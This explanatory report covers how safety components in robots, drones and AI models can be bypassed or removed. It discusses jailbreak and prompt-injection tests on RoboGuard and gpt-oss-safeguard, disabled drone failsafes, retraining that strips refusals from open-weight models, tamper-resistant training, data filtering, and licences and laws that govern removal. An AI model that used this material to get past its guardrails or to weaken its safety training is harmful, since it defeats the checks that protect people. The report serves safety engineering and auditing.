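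*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so choosing a more accurate checker also has a drawback. In the example, though, the more accurate checker would keep its advantage over the one from another family until the correlation rose from 0.36 to about 0.51.

The objection is largely right, and buying the guardrail from a different company does little to address it. But a similar model can still be a useful checker. In the example, even a checker from the same model family as the agent catches about half of the agent's errors.

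A more promising kind of independence is to keep the attacker's text away from the safety check, as RoboGuard does. This let RoboGuard stop most jailbreaks in experiments, even though the same model, GPT-4o, wrote both the robot's plans and the safety constraints. The separation doesn't help when the planner and the safety check lack the same information. If the robot's map leaves out a person, RoboGuard won't write a constraint to protect that person.

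A classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard has to read the text it judges, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller version of the classifier resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model OpenAI had trained it from. The test used the classifier as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, so the results don't show how often it would fail as a guardrail. But they are a good reason to include such attacks when testing a guardrail.

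### Limits that don't depend on a model

Some limits avoid shared mistakes. If ros2_control caps the warehouse vehicle at 0.5 m/s, the cap applies whether the language model understood the request, misread it or followed an attacker's instructions. OpenShell's proxy likewise blocks an unlisted address regardless of why the agent is contacting it.

These limits reduce the damage from bad decisions but don't prevent them. A vehicle limited to 0.5 m/s can still park in front of a fire exit, and an agent with access to only one website can still post a customer's address there. Preventing either requires a check that takes the context into account, which for open-ended tasks usually means using another model.

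A limit can also depend on a model through its input data. The speed cap needs only the requested speed or a wheel sensor reading. AEGIS also uses exact mathematics, but it relies on a model to identify what to avoid. An auditor should therefore trace each input to its source before accepting that a limit is independent of the model.

Designers can sometimes remove the dependence by assuming the worst. The household robot could treat everything it carries as hot and always stay 1.0 m from people. It would no longer need to recognise a hot pan. But it also couldn't pass anyone in a normal hallway or hand over a glass of water, so its owner would soon have a good reason to turn the rule off.

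### Who can get around a "non-bypassable" check?

Kim and colleagues' gates are "non-bypassable" for the model on a running robot, but an integrator who can edit the code could bypass them. With AEGIS, the integrator could connect the model directly to the arm's controller. With RoboGuard, the integrator might only need to delete the list of rules. RoboGuard would keep running and checking plans but would have no rules to enforce.

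An operator can replace OpenShell's network policy with a single command. The policy is a text file, and NVIDIA suggests keeping it under version control so that others can review every change. An auditor should also ask for the running sandbox's policy, because it includes any addresses an operator approved during operation, which may be missing from the integrator's original file.

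## Is built-in safety harder to remove?

An integrator can bypass a separate guardrail by editing a few lines. Whether built-in safety is harder to remove depends on how developers build it in. If they write a safeguard into the core source code, they often add a setting that turns it off. If they train a model to behave safely, later training can weaken that behaviour, even by accident. They can also leave a dangerous ability out of the model's training, which is usually the hardest to undo because someone has to teach the model what it never learned.

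### Failsafes that a setting turns off

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source flight controllers, the software that stabilises and steers a drone. Their core code includes failsafes, which take over when something goes wrong, for instance by flying the drone home when it loses contact with the pilot. It also includes geofences, virtual boundaries that keep the drone within a chosen area.

Users can switch off many of these protections without changing the code. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists "Disabled" among the possible responses to losing the pilot's control signal or the data link to the ground. QGroundControl, a program for configuring drones, offers the same choice for ArduPilot's ground-station and throttle failsafes. ArduPilot also lets pilots assign a transmitter switch to turn all fences on or off. On DeltaQuad drones, setting the fence radius to 0 disables the horizontal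 fence. Each of these changes is easier than removing Nav2's Collision Monitor from a launch file.

There are good reasons for such settings. A drone that maps a large area on a pre-planned route may leave the range of the pilot's transmitter, and it could not finish the map if it turned back every time. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a parameter that turns off the signal-loss failsafe only in chosen automatic modes, so the failsafe still works when the pilot flies by hand.

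Keeping the failsafes in one program also makes them easier to coordinate. If several trigger at once, PX4 takes the most severe action. For example, if one failsafe is set to return the drone and another to land it, the drone lands. An integrator who combines safety nodes from different projects has to work out these priorities alone.

But protections in the same program can depend on each other in ways that a user may miss. ArduPilot's fence needs a reliable GPS position, so the project's *Cylindrical Fence* warns users not to disable the pre-takeoff GPS check or the failsafe for unreliable position estimates while the fence is on. On multicopters, the software disables the fence if that failsafe triggers and the drone loses GPS in flight.

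ArduPilot has an option that makes the fence harder to override by blocking all flight mode changes from when the drone crosses the boundary until it is back inside. In the forum thread *Flightmode Change After Geofence Breach*, the owner of an experimental aircraft worried that it would stop responding to the pilot and fail to return. A respondent confirmed that the option blocks the pilot's mode changes too, which is why it is off by default on multicopters. The option exists for regulatory compliance, but it is dangerous when the fence itself is wrong.

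### DJI withdraws its no-fly zones

The drone maker DJI sells a closed system, so its customers can't easily remove a restriction by editing the code or changing a parameter. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI's drones compared their GPS position with a map and would not enter restricted airspace. Users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some zones.

In January 2025, DJI itself removed the block from most of its drones in the United States. The flight app now only shows a warning in the former no-fly zones. DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier (DJI, 2025). Operators received the change by connecting the app to the internet and pressing "Update".

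DJI gave several reasons. Aviation authorities hold the operator responsible for a flight. In more than ten years they had not made geofencing mandatory and had preferred measures such as drone identification. Pilots with instant approval from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, which could delay rescue services. DJI's zones around airports also didn't always match the FAA's.

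DJI could have fixed the delays and mismatched maps without removing the geofence, by using the FAA's map and automatically accepting the agency's approvals. Its main reason for the removal therefore seems to be that operators should decide for themselves where to fly. DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but gives no incident figures in its announcement. It also calls the geofence an educational tool, although the geofence enforced a rule by preventing drones from entering certain areas.

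Closed code made it harder for one owner to remove the restriction but very easy for the vendor to remove it from a whole fleet. An open-source project can drop a safeguard too, but users who want to keep it can maintain a fork.

### Training a robot to cause less damage

A robot's model can learn to avoid collisions in the same training that teaches it to do its job. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this with a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Unsafe events, such as bumping into furniture or knocking over something fragile, added to a safety cost. The training problem was:

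maximise the expected task reward, subject to expected safety cost ≤ b

To solve it, the training subtracts a penalty for safety costs from the reward. The penalty grows while the average cost is above the limit b and shrinks when the cost is below it. The team set b at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success. For finding objects, this gives:

b = 0.2 × 11.6 ≈ 2.3 per attempt

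The limit therefore allows an average of more than two unsafe events per attempt, and a single attempt can have many more. Hu and colleagues, whose AEGIS filter takes the opposite approach, object that such training treats safety as a soft goal and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot is running.

The results were still a large improvement.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Safety cost, FLaRe | Safety cost, SafeVLA |
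|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total safety cost fell by 84% and success rose by about 3 percentage points on average, so this robot became safer without losing performance. On impossible tasks, it also caused less damage than FLaRe, with an average cost of 2.2 compared with 71.7.

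Cruder training did involve a trade-off. When the team added safety costs to FLaRe as a penalty, success at finding and picking up an object fell from 60.5% to 45%, and the safety cost was still 18.2. A stricter limit for SafeVLA, at 10% of FLaRe's cost, may also have reduced success slightly. When the robot was trained in simple rooms without the deliberately difficult hazards, it found the object only 64.5% of the time, and its safety cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

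Zhang and colleagues describe the learned behaviour as robust to new surroundings. But changing the colours raised the cost score for picking up an object almost fivefold, from 0.37 to 1.82, which was still well below FLaRe's 7.1. They also ran the model on a real two-armed robot for one type of task, but provide videos rather than collision counts.

Later work has further improved both safety and task success. *ShieldVLA* (2026) presents a method that estimates from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. The model learns to pursue its task when it can do so safely and to recover when it is close to danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. Much of this research relies on simulation because, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, trials on real robots are expensive and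 unsafe ones have physical consequences.

### Does safety training survive retraining?

Integrators may retrain a robot's model for a new gripper or building. SafeVLA's robustness tests changed the colours, lighting and materials around the robot, not the model's weights, so they don't show whether the safe behaviour would remain after such retraining.

The best evidence comes from language models. Further training can weaken an open-weight model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the new training data is harmless. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals could be weakened in all 21 models tested, with the models' general abilities largely intact. Most of these models had at most 8 billion parameters, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

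Researchers have tried to prevent this with tamper-resistant training. One method, TAR, simulates hostile retraining while the model is still being trained and adjusts the weights so that such retraining has less effect. Hossain and colleagues tested a model released by TAR's developers and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. After the most damaging retraining, the protected model scored about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected one.

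The protection made the TAR model much less capable, even before anyone tampered with it. It scored about 0.18 on a general knowledge and reasoning test, compared with 0.45 for the original. Eight percentage points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Most integrators would probably choose an unprotected model over one that had lost so much ability.

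Hossain and colleagues also applied seven protection methods to three models themselves. None reliably withstood strong retraining without harming the model's abilities. Two of the methods greatly reduced the Llama models' general abilities, yet harmful behaviour was still easy to restore.

The methods did better against milder retraining with only a little harmful material. After the team tuned one method, Booster, for this case, it reduced one model's harmfulness score after retraining from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Another method, CRL, lowered a model's score after harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be more useful for protecting honest integrators from accidents than for stopping someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

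A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers often claim their safety methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (each step is one adjustment of the model's weights). When other teams tested the methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Each developer had chosen its own attacks and measurements, so the original claims are hard to compare. Integrators should therefore give more weight to independent tests.

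### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. Developers can instead remove the relevant material from the data before training, so that the model never acquires that knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered biology text that could be relevant to weapons from the training data, and measured the result with less dangerous questions on related subjects. The filter searched documents for listed terms. In one version, a small classifier also reviewed some of the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones were lost. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and removed about 8% of the documents from the main training phase.

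The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, whereas a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working.

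Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't very large and that someone able to retrain a model could train it for longer. They expect getting good training data to be the main obstacle. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

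Filtering has two other limits. The models could still use the missing information if someone included it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might be able to look it up. A safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. Filtering also seems not to work for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because such tendencies don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.

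Filtering training data can't do much to prevent robot collisions, because the movement that carries a box across a room can also hit a person, so developers can't leave it out. They can limit the hardware instead. If a vehicle's motors can't drive it faster than 0.5 m/s on a level floor, retraining its model won't change that. Unlike a speed cap in ROS, such a physical limit also counts under ISO 13849.

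### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a similar approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger open-weight model that it introduced in October 2026. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

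| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reduced the 57.2-percentage-point gain that the new training would have produced by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at exploiting software flaws than its predecessor.

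One likely reason is that Moonshot built on an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so leaving material out of the new training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. The subject is also harder to isolate than specialised biology. Moonshot trained the model extensively for programming, and a model good at finding and fixing bugs has many of the skills needed to exploit them.

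These scores also don't show how much retraining would regain the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 4 November. Once people have downloaded them, the company can't recall or correct the copies if the cuts turn out to be too weak.

### What removal takes and what it leaves behind

The table compares how much work it takes to remove each kind of safety and how easily an inspector would notice.

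| Where the safety is | What removal usually takes | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate component | Editing a start-up file, or using an off switch | A program missing from the list |
| Core code with a setting | Seconds, and no programming | A changed value |
| Core code without a setting | A programmer to edit, rebuild and test the software | Changed lines, if the source is available |
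| Trained behaviour | Computing power and some machine-learning skill, or an accident during ordinary retraining | Different weights, with no indication of what the change does |
| Missing capability | Suitable data, knowledge of the subject and more retraining, or sometimes just a document with the missing facts | Different weights if someone retrained the model, and nothing in the weights if someone supplied a document |

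As with openpilot forks, the effort in the middle column may deter only the first person to remove the safety component, since others can install what that person publishes. The effort still matters if few people have a reason to remove the component, or if those who remove it don't share the result.

An inspector can detect a deleted safety module by comparing the running programs with a list of those that should be there. For source code, comparison tools show every changed line. The inspector still needs to check that each safety module is connected and working, but knows which components to examine.

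A retrained model may have the same name, size and file format as before, and do its normal work just as well. An inspector can confirm that the weights are the original ones if their checksum matches the one the developer published. A different checksum shows only that the file has changed, which could mean that someone removed a safeguard, adapted the model to a new gripper or converted the file to save memory. Usually the only way to find out is to test the model's behaviour.

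Such tests can easily miss a dangerous change. Suppose a robot's model originally caused a collision in 1 of 1,000 test scenes, and after retraining it does so in 1 of 100. If an inspector tries 100 randomly chosen scenes, the chance of seeing no collision at all is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The inspector would need about 300 scenes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. They would also need the original model's results for comparison, since one collision doesn't show that retraining made the robot worse.

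An integrator who retrains a model should therefore keep the original weights and run the same safety tests on both versions. A speed limit or stop function outside the model also helps because retraining doesn't change its code or settings. But retraining may change how often the robot needs it. A tenfold rise in the interventions logged by the stop function, for example, may be the first sign that the model has lost some of its safety training.

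## Can a licence stop people removing safety components?

An open-source licence can't stop people removing a safety component, because it must by definition let them change the code. It can make the removal easier to discover. Some AI companies use licences that forbid removal, but those licences aren't open source. A manufacturer can also lock a device so that it won't run modified software, although version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), a common licence, restricts such locks on consumer products.

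### Deleting a safety node under MIT, Apache and the GPL

Nav2's Collision Monitor is under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its package entry at OpenEmbedded, and openpilot is under the MIT licence. Both licences are permissive, so a company may delete the safety code and sell the result without publishing its source. The MIT licence only requires copies to keep the copyright and licence notice. Apache 2.0 also requires anyone who distributes a changed file to mark it as changed, so an integrator who removes the monitor from Nav2's launch file has to mark that file, but doesn't have to explain the change. This requirement doesn't apply to the monitor's own files if the integrator deletes them.

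The GPL allows the deletion too, but anyone who sells a robot with GPL software on it has to offer the buyer that software's source code. The buyer or the buyer's auditor can then compare the code with the upstream version and find the missing check. If openpilot had been under the GPL, sunnypilot couldn't have released its panda safety code only in compiled form, as it did until July 2024.

The duty to provide source code begins when the software is passed to someone else. A factory that removes a stop function from its own robots can keep the modified code to itself, and GPLv3 expressly lets it hire a contractor to do the work. The people who work beside those robots have no right to see the source.

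### Which robots does the GPLv3 rule cover?

Source code is less useful if the device won't run a modified version. TiVo's digital video recorders ran Linux but accepted only software TiVo had signed, a practice critics named "tivoization". The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which writes the GPL, responded in section 6 of GPLv3 by requiring a company that sells a "User Product" containing GPLv3 software to supply "Installation Information" along with the source code.

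A User Product is either something people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, or something designed or sold to be part of a home. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that this depends on how that kind of product is typically used, not on who buys it. Doubtful cases count as consumer products, and a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by labelling a household device "for professionals". Industrial uses exempt a product only if they are "the only significant mode of use", according to the licence text in ManualsLib's *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*.

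| Robot | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Households are its normal users |
| The same vacuum cleaner, bought by a hotel | Yes | The kind of product decides, whoever buys it |
| Household robot on a two-year lease | Yes | The rule includes transfers for a fixed term |
| 300 kg warehouse vehicle | No | It has only industrial uses |
| Humanoid sold to both factories and homes | Probably | Factory use is not its only significant use |

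The FSF limited the rule to consumer products because it saw most of the locked devices there, and said it was ready to extend the rule if the problem spread.

Even a household robot is exempt from the rule if it contains no GPLv3 software. ROS 2 is under Apache 2.0 and the Linux kernel is under GPLv2, so a manufacturer could build a robot's software from these two and lock all of it.

### What the manufacturer has to hand over

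Under GPLv3, Installation Information means whatever the owner needs to install and run a modified version, including passwords and signing keys. Suppose a robot vacuum accepts only signed software and its navigation program is under GPLv3. The manufacturer has to give the owner the key, or some other way to get modified software accepted. The owner could then delete the check that keeps the vacuum from falling down the stairs.

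The manufacturer also mustn't let the device prevent or interfere with the modified program "solely because modification has been made". The word "solely" leaves room for safety components, such as a separate controller that stops the vacuum when it moves too fast, whether the software is original or modified. A controller that cut the motors whenever it found unofficial software would probably break the rule. A lower speed limit for unofficial software is harder to classify, since the modified program still runs but can do less.

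The rule has exceptions. It doesn't apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install modified software, for example because the program is in permanent memory. A stop function stored that way would be very hard to remove, but nobody could correct it either. The Humble version of the Collision Monitor, for instance, lets a robot keep driving when its scanner has failed, and that fault could never be fixed if the software were in permanent memory. The manufacturer also doesn't have to provide support or a warranty for the modified software or the device it runs on. A network operator may block a device if the modification seriously harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

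A company that makes factory robots may keep the keys that lock their software. But under section 3 of GPLv3, which isn't limited to consumer products, it gives up the legal power to forbid customers from breaking that lock to change the GPLv3 software.

These duties apply only to the GPLv3 program, which gives manufacturers a reason to choose modular safety. They can put the stop function in a separate program under another licence, run it on its own locked processor and provide the keys to everything else. If the stop function is part of a GPLv3 planner, anyone who can replace the planner can also replace the stop function.

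### Should a robot refuse modified software?

The FSF considers locks "fundamentally incompatible" with protecting users' freedom to change software. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, takes a narrower view of what a licence should do. In *GPLv2 affirmation…* (2025), he wrote that the kernel's licence, GPLv2, is about making source code available and doesn't extend to the hardware.

He was welcoming a court ruling on Vizio televisions. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, had sued Vizio for the source code of the GPL software on them. In December 2025 a California court decided that GPLv2 doesn't oblige manufacturers to let owners reinstall modified software and keep the product working, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026). The Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025)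 that it had never asked for this. It wants the installation scripts, and accepts that Vizio's own television app may stop working on a modified set. In its view, even GPLv3 doesn't require the whole device to keep working properly. A robot manufacturer could use that reading to defend a lower speed limit for robots running unofficial software.

There is also a commercial argument for licences that allow locks. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, argues that if the Linux kernel had moved to GPLv3, much of the industry built around it might have switched to something else. A robotics project that adopted GPLv3 to keep household robots open would run the same risk.

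None of this deals with machines that can injure people, but a comment below Corbet's article does. The commenter, who has worked on potentially dangerous products, believes that buyers own their devices and should be able to modify them, but doubts that owners would consider possible failures as thoroughly as a formal safety process does. The commenter proposes dividing such products into a "safe" part, which can be reinstalled only with secret keys, and an "open" part, which doesn't need them.

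The case against locks is also partly about safety. A robot may outlast its manufacturer's support, and a lock then keeps the owner from fixing a dangerous bug. Locks also make inspection harder because, as noted in a reply to Torvalds, people who can't install the program they have compiled can't confirm that the device runs the published source. The manufacturer can solve this second problem without removing the lock by publishing the exact build steps and letting auditors read the installed program. Auditors can then compile the source themselves and compare the result with what is installed.

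A lock also restrains only the customer and not the manufacturer, as DJI showed when it removed its own no-fly zones.

Some devices compromise with a developer mode. According to another comment on Corbet's article, Sophos publishes a signing key that its Wi-Fi access points accept after the owner connects a cable and changes a setting. If the access point still runs the official firmware, it either reverses the change or alerts the administrator. A warehouse robot could have a similar mode in which a separate controller limits it to 0.3 m/s and switches on a warning light so that people nearby know someone has changed its software.

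### Drone Remote ID and a lockable module

US rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, a function called Remote ID. Under the rule quoted in the forum thread *ArduPilot OpenDroneID Support*, manufacturers must design drones in a way that "reduces the ability of a person to tamper with" this function. This requirement is awkward for ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot, because its users can replace any part of the code.

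ArduPilot's developers wrote ArduRemoteID, separate firmware that turns a small circuit board into a Remote ID transmitter. The company that sells the board can choose how firmly to lock it. The README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces and which also exists in a copy kept in a fork, describes these levels:

| Lock level | Effect |
|---|---|
| −1 | The board's web page accepts any firmware |
| 0 | The web page accepts only signed firmware made for that board |
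| 1 | Changes to settings need a signed command too |
| 2 | The board permanently blocks every other way of installing firmware |

A module that has its own GPS and battery doesn't depend on the autopilot, so the owner can change all the flight software without affecting the broadcast. (The owner can also leave the module at home, which no software lock prevents.)

Other modules get their position from the autopilot, and modified flight software could send them a false one. Drones with built-in Remote ID therefore need the lock to cover the autopilot too. ArduPilot's *Building Firmware for Production* tells manufacturers to make the Remote ID settings read-only and give the autopilot a special board number. The bootloader, the small program that starts the autopilot, then rejects firmware with a different number.

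This is a fairly weak lock, since a programmer can compile modified firmware with the same number. Manufacturers can use signed firmware and a locked bootloader instead. But ArduPilot is under GPLv3, so a company that did this on a consumer drone would probably have to give its customers the means to install their own version, including one without the Remote ID checks. The rule calls for less tampering but doesn't specify how much less. A user in *Offical Copter Release with Remote ID Support* argues that nobody could make ArduPilot completely tamper-proof without destroying its openness.

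Buyers can also choose a module whose code they can't inspect. The Cube ID, for instance, runs proprietary firmware, according to PX4's *Remote ID (Open Drone ID)*.

### TP-Link locks the whole router

The FCC, which regulates radio equipment in the United States, faced a similar problem with Wi-Fi routers. Some people had modified their routers' software in ways that caused interference with airport weather radars. The FCC therefore required manufacturers of 5 GHz equipment to prevent software changes that would break the radio rules. Its March 2015 guidance appeared to encourage manufacturers to block DD-WRT, a popular open-source replacement for router software, according to the digital rights group EFF (2016).

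TP-Link sold routers on which users could raise the transmission power by selecting another country in the settings. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) recounts that the company's fix blocked every change to the software, including open-source replacements that had nothing to do with the radio. iFixit reports that the FCC's chief engineer, Julius Knapp, said the agency didn't want manufacturers to prevent all modifications. But according to EFF, the FCC clarified this only in November 2015, after TP-Link had begun to lock out other software.

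In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could again install third-party software. CommLawBlog found the second commitment remarkable because no FCC rule requires a router to accept such software. At the FCC's suggestion, TP-Link then required third-party developers to show that their software gave no access to the radio's frequency or power settings.

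EFF saw two ways for a manufacturer to satisfy the FCC and still allow open-source software. The manufacturer could lock only the low-level firmware that controls the radio, or build a radio that physically can't exceed the limits. EFF disliked the first option because the owner would never control the whole device. That option still restricts owners much less than TP-Link's original fix, which also kept them from repairing security holes the company had neglected.

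A manufacturer can lock one component and leave users free to change everything else if that component can enforce the rule without relying on the rest of the system. A radio with its own power limit can do this, as can a Remote ID module with its own GPS. On the warehouse vehicle, a safety-rated controller with its own scanner and connection to the motor drives can too, so the manufacturer could lock it and leave ROS open.

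If a manufacturer locked only the code of Nav2's Collision Monitor, an integrator could still rename a topic and send commands that bypass it. To prevent that, the manufacturer would also have to lock the launch files, the motor driver and the operating system, which would leave the owner about as little freedom as TP-Link's customers had.

### Licences that forbid harm

Some developers want to forbid dangerous uses in the licence. The Hippocratic License, which the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke introduced in 2019, prohibits uses that violate human rights. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which cover models such as BLOOM and the early versions of Stable Diffusion, list forbidden uses. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

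These licences conflict with the Open Source Definition, the list of criteria that the Open Source Initiative uses to approve licences. Under one criterion, a licence can't restrict the use of software in any "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The free software movement has an equivalent principle, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, which the Software Freedom Conservancy lists first in its guide to the GPL.

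Use restrictions work badly for software made of many parts, although their supporters reasonably argue that a developer shouldn't have to help people do serious harm. A ROS robot may combine hundreds of packages. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, the integrator would have to check every list and settle any contradictions before selling the robot.

Use restrictions also do little to protect safety components. A licence that forbids harming people doesn't forbid deleting a collision monitor, and an integrator who deletes one usually doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

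### Licences that require a guardrail

NVIDIA has gone further with some of its AI models. Under an early version of its Open Model License, in use in April 2025, anyone who disabled or weakened a model's safety guardrail automatically lost the right to use the model. Taken literally, this applied even to an integrator who replaced a guardrail with a better one. The version published in October 2025 fixes this by letting users remove a guardrail if they have a "substantially similar" one that suits their use.

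The clause covers guardrails "contained in the Model", and the licence defines the model to include its software and configuration files as well as its weights. The clause therefore protects both modular and built-in safety, as long as NVIDIA supplies them together. An integrator could breach it by accident when safety is built in, because even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safety training. A company that retrains a robot's model for a new gripper might lose its licence without noticing.

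A research licence that NVIDIA published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, requires users to pass every input through ShieldGemma-2B, a separate Google safety model that checks for sexual, dangerous, hateful or harassing content. The requirement also applies to modified versions. But naming one component in a licence ties users to it even after something better appears. This licence also permits only non-commercial use on NVIDIA's own processors, so it is not open source.

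Clauses like these contradict the Open Source Definition, which requires a licence to allow modified versions. NVIDIA seems aware of the conflict, since it says its Community Model License restricts both bypassing guardrails and any use that would bring the models under an open-source licence. Its newer Open Model Agreement, released in April (NVIDIA, 2026), has no guardrail clause.

To enforce a guardrail clause, NVIDIA would first have to discover a breach, which is unlikely when the model runs on a robot inside a warehouse. It might then have to go to court, which can be slow even for the GPL's best-known duty, providing source code. In the Vizio case, the Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018 and sued in 2021. A jury was due to begin hearing the case on 10 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry*.

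The law firm Baker Botts points out that the Conservancy is suing as a customer and didn't write the software. If it wins, other buyers might also be able to sue for source code, including robot owners who want to inspect their robot's safety code.

### Names, marks and services

A project can also leave its licence open and withhold something else from people who remove the safety component.

| What the project controls | What an integrator loses by removing the component | Who can ignore the loss |
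|---|---|---|
| Trademark | The right to use the project's name | Companies that don't advertise which software they use |
| Certification mark | A label that tells buyers an outside body has checked the robot | Companies whose customers don't ask for the label |
| Online services | Updates, data storage or remote support | Owners who run the robot offline |

Trademark conditions fit well with open-source licences. The Open Source Definition lets a licence require modified versions to have a different name or version number, and GPLv3 lets developers refuse permission to use their trademarks. For example, comma.ai doesn't let forks keep the openpilot name if they change the safety code. This works because drivers look for that name. A warehouse operator buying a robot may never have heard of Nav2, so losing the name would not hurt the robot's manufacturer.

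A certification mark could be more useful to a robot's buyer than a trademark on the monitor, which only identifies where the code came from. The certification mark's owner sets a standard and lets other companies use the mark on products that meet it. That standard could require a test of the finished robot with the monitor switched on and a stop zone long enough for its brakes. The manufacturer could still sell a modified robot without the mark. The drawback is the cost of testing each model and checking it again after updates that affect stopping.

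Withholding services is easier because the project can do it from its own servers, as comma.ai does with banned forks. Under GPLv3, though, a company that sells household robots may be less free to do this. The licence lets it refuse updates and support for modified software, but it can deny network access only if the modification harms the network or breaks its communication rules. Making a robot's stop zone 30 cm too short does not meet either condition, so the company could not deny access on that basis.

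## Who is responsible after an integrator changes the safety component?

In the European Union, the company that sells a robot under its own name is responsible for the whole robot, including any open-source code in it. A customer who later changes the safety component can take over that responsibility, but many changes are too small to transfer it. In the United States, more depends on employers' duties and on lawsuits after an accident.

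Suppose a company builds the 300 kg warehouse vehicle from the earlier sections on a fork of Nav2. The company replaces the Collision Monitor with its own program, which uses a trained model to recognise people in camera images, and sells the first vehicles to a German warehouse in March 2027. Four EU laws are relevant, and they start to apply at different times.

| Law | Subject | When it applies |
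|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injuries and damage | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines | From 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of products with software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

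The company can't choose which machinery rules to follow. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers must use the old Machinery Directive through 19 January 2027 and only the new Regulation from 20 January 2027.

### The seller answers for the whole vehicle

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The company, not Nav2's maintainers, is therefore the vehicle's manufacturer. Because the company replaced the monitor before the first sale, the change is part of the vehicle's design. The company has to assess the risks, compile technical documentation, declare that the vehicle meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. The disclaimer in Nav2's licence doesn't reduce these duties.

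Most of the requirements leave the software design open. An autonomous vehicle must stay in an area surrounded by guards or protective devices, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. The company therefore couldn't sell a vehicle that has no way to detect people for use in a shared warehouse. If part of a protective device fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. The Humble version of the Collision Monitor would not meet this rule on its own, because it lets a robot keep driving with a failed scanner.

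### When does software count as a safety component?

The Machinery Regulation expressly includes software in its definition of a safety component, which has four main conditions:

- The developer designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- The supplier places it on the market independently of the machine.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

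The last condition describes modular safety quite well, since a robot still drives after someone removes its collision monitor. But the company's camera program doesn't meet the second condition because the company sells it only inside the vehicle, so the program is legally part of the machine. If the company also sold it to other robot makers, the program would become a safety component with its own documentation and CE mark.

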